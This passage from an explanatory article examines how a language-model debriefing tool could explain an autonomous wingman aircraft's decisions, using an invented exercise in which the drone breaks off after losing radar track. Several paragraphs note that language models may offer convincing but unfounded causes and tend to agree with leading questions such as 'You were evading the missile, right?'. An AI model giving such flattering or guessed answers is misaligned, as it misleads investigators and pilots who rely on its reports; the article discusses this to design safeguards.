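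Those experiments used language models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models are much better at reading long files, so they should make fewer simple misreadings. They still won't be able to find a cause that nobody recorded, and a more capable model may produce a more convincing guess instead.

A better design may help more than a better model. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a home robot with separate explainers for its parts. If part of a task failed, the system sent the person's question to the explainer for that part. Each explainer used a method suited to its subject. The explainer for the pizza recommendation program ranked the ingredients by their influence on the choice. The one for the robot's requests for human help used a causal model to work out what change would have led to success.

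Across 180 combinations of scenario and question, this system was faster than the simpler alternatives, including a single language model for everything, and better at finding the root cause and leaving out false facts. The robot's tasks were simple and no enemy was trying to confuse it, but the idea suits a wingman. Questions about a geographic limit could go to the safety monitor's log and questions about a radar track to the tracker. Only the remaining questions would go to a method for explaining the learned policy.

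### One question, three records

Return to the wingman that turned away from its target, and suppose that it happened in an exercise with simulated missiles. The pilot asks, "Why did you break off?" These are the invented facts:

- At 10:14:02.0, an enemy aircraft launches a missile at the crewed fighter.
- At 10:14:05.0, the wingman's radar loses its target.
- At 10:14:05.4, the wingman's learned policy commands a turn to the south.

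The policy turned because of the lost track. The turn then pointed the radar away from the target, so the wingman never found it again.

If ARCADE had only the positions of the aircraft and the missile, it would probably answer that the wingman was evading the missile, because missiles are a common reason to turn and the timing fits. The positions would show when the wingman turned and what was nearby, but the reason would come from the language model's general knowledge of air combat.

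A record of the policy's inputs and outputs would be much more useful. Suppose it shows that no missile warning reached the policy and that the radar track disappeared 0.4 seconds before the command. The simple missile explanation is then false, although the policy might have reacted to the crewed fighter's evasive turn. The lost track is a strong candidate for the cause, but other inputs were changing too.

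The policy's internal values could further narrow down why the aircraft turned. If the policy chose actions by their Q-values, the record might show that the value of continuing fell from 38 to 29 when the track disappeared, while the value of turning away stayed at 33. The aircraft would then have turned because the value of continuing fell, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden evasive reaction. If the values were split by type of reward, analysts could also see which expected reward fell, but they could not prove from these numbers which input caused the fall.

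| Record | What an answer could state | What would still be a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | The wingman turned 3.4 seconds after the launch | Whether the missile mattered |
| Policy's inputs and outputs | It received no missile warning, and lost its track just before turning | Whether the lost track caused the turn |
| Internal values as well | Continuing lost value when the track disappeared | Which input lowered the value |

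To determine the cause, engineers would have to rerun the moment with the track restored and see whether the wingman kept going. ARCADE could report the result of that rerun, but it couldn't derive it from the log alone.

The way developers write the log can also mislead. Gu and colleagues record events rather than every observation and action at a fixed rate, because a shorter file is easier to analyse. That is reasonable in Minecraft, but in this fight a logger might wait a second before recording a track as lost, to keep brief dropouts out of the file. It would then date the loss to 10:14:06.0, after the turn. A language model reading that file could conclude that the wingman lost its target because it turned, which reverses cause and effect.

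Limited storage does not justify such shortcuts. A policy with 50 inputs, recorded ten times a second for two hours, produces 3.6 million numbers, or about 14 megabytes at four bytes each, which would easily fit on a memory card. The raw radar data would be far larger. The record of the policy's inputs is too long to send to a language model with every question, so the aircraft should keep the full record and the debriefing tool should search it.

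With this record, pilots could find two of the three kinds of error without knowing the policy's reasons. They could find perception errors by comparing the policy's inputs with the true positions of the aircraft, and execution errors by comparing the commanded turn with the one the aircraft flew. Only decision errors require an explanation of how the policy chose. True positions are available after an exercise, when every participant can share its recording, but an enemy won't share its recording after combat.

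### From a debriefing aid to evidence

A wrong answer in a debrief can affect every aircraft. Benitez describes a process in which developers use a lesson from one debrief to update the software on all of them, perhaps three or six weeks later. If ARCADE attributed an abandoned target to a missile when the cause was a radar dropout, engineers might adjust how wingmen evade and leave them just as likely to abandon a target after the next dropout.

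A commander or investigator needs stronger safeguards, because the answer may affect whether someone is blamed. ARCADE should attach the relevant entry and its exact time to each factual statement. It should also label any cause as an inference unless the record includes the rule that fired or engineers have rerun the decision. Sometimes the data can't settle the question, and a tool built to answer like a pilot may be poor at reporting that.

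Along with the flight data, investigators would need to preserve the version of the language model, the written description of the wingman, and the wording of each question, because the answer may depend on any of them. Language models tend to agree with the people who question them, so a leading question such as "You were evading the missile, right?" may produce a yes even if the wingman was doing something else. Love and colleagues set their language model to give the same output for the same input. This would let a second investigator reproduce an answer, but it would not show that the answer was true.

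The description of the wingman needs to be checked independently, because the company that wrote the mission autonomy knows it best and has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. An investigator should be able to compare the description with test results for the exact version that flew.

Before anyone relies on ARCADE in an inquiry, the laboratory should test it on flights with deliberately planted faults. Love and colleagues offer a suitably strict score, which counts an explanation as accurate only if it contains the true root cause and no false facts. The test should include many cases like the invented one, in which an obvious explanation is wrong. If ARCADE got 59 such cases right in a row, testers could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar cases was below 5%.

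Some of a commander's most important questions can be answered without knowing the policy's reasons, such as whether the wingman received the order to hold fire or whether the pilot had approved the target. Shield AI has an experimental tool that examines message traffic between aircraft, so a user can check, for example, whether one CCA received a piece of information from another. Stassis reported that several CCAs now fly together, which makes such checks more useful. The tool also displays the active behaviour tree, which is enough to explain scripted decisions but not learned ones. Benitez says the company uses reinforcement learning "where it makes sense".

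Pilots will also need to keep practising without the tool. Heather Penney, who hosts the Mitchell Institute's podcast, worries that ready-made reconstructions could weaken their ability to trace a mistake to its cause. O'Mara thinks this should be decided on evidence, since instructors once raised similar objections to better recordings. An air force could test this by having some crews reconstruct part of each mission from the raw data before they see ARCADE's version. This would also keep those crews in practice, and comparing the two versions would catch some of the program's errors.
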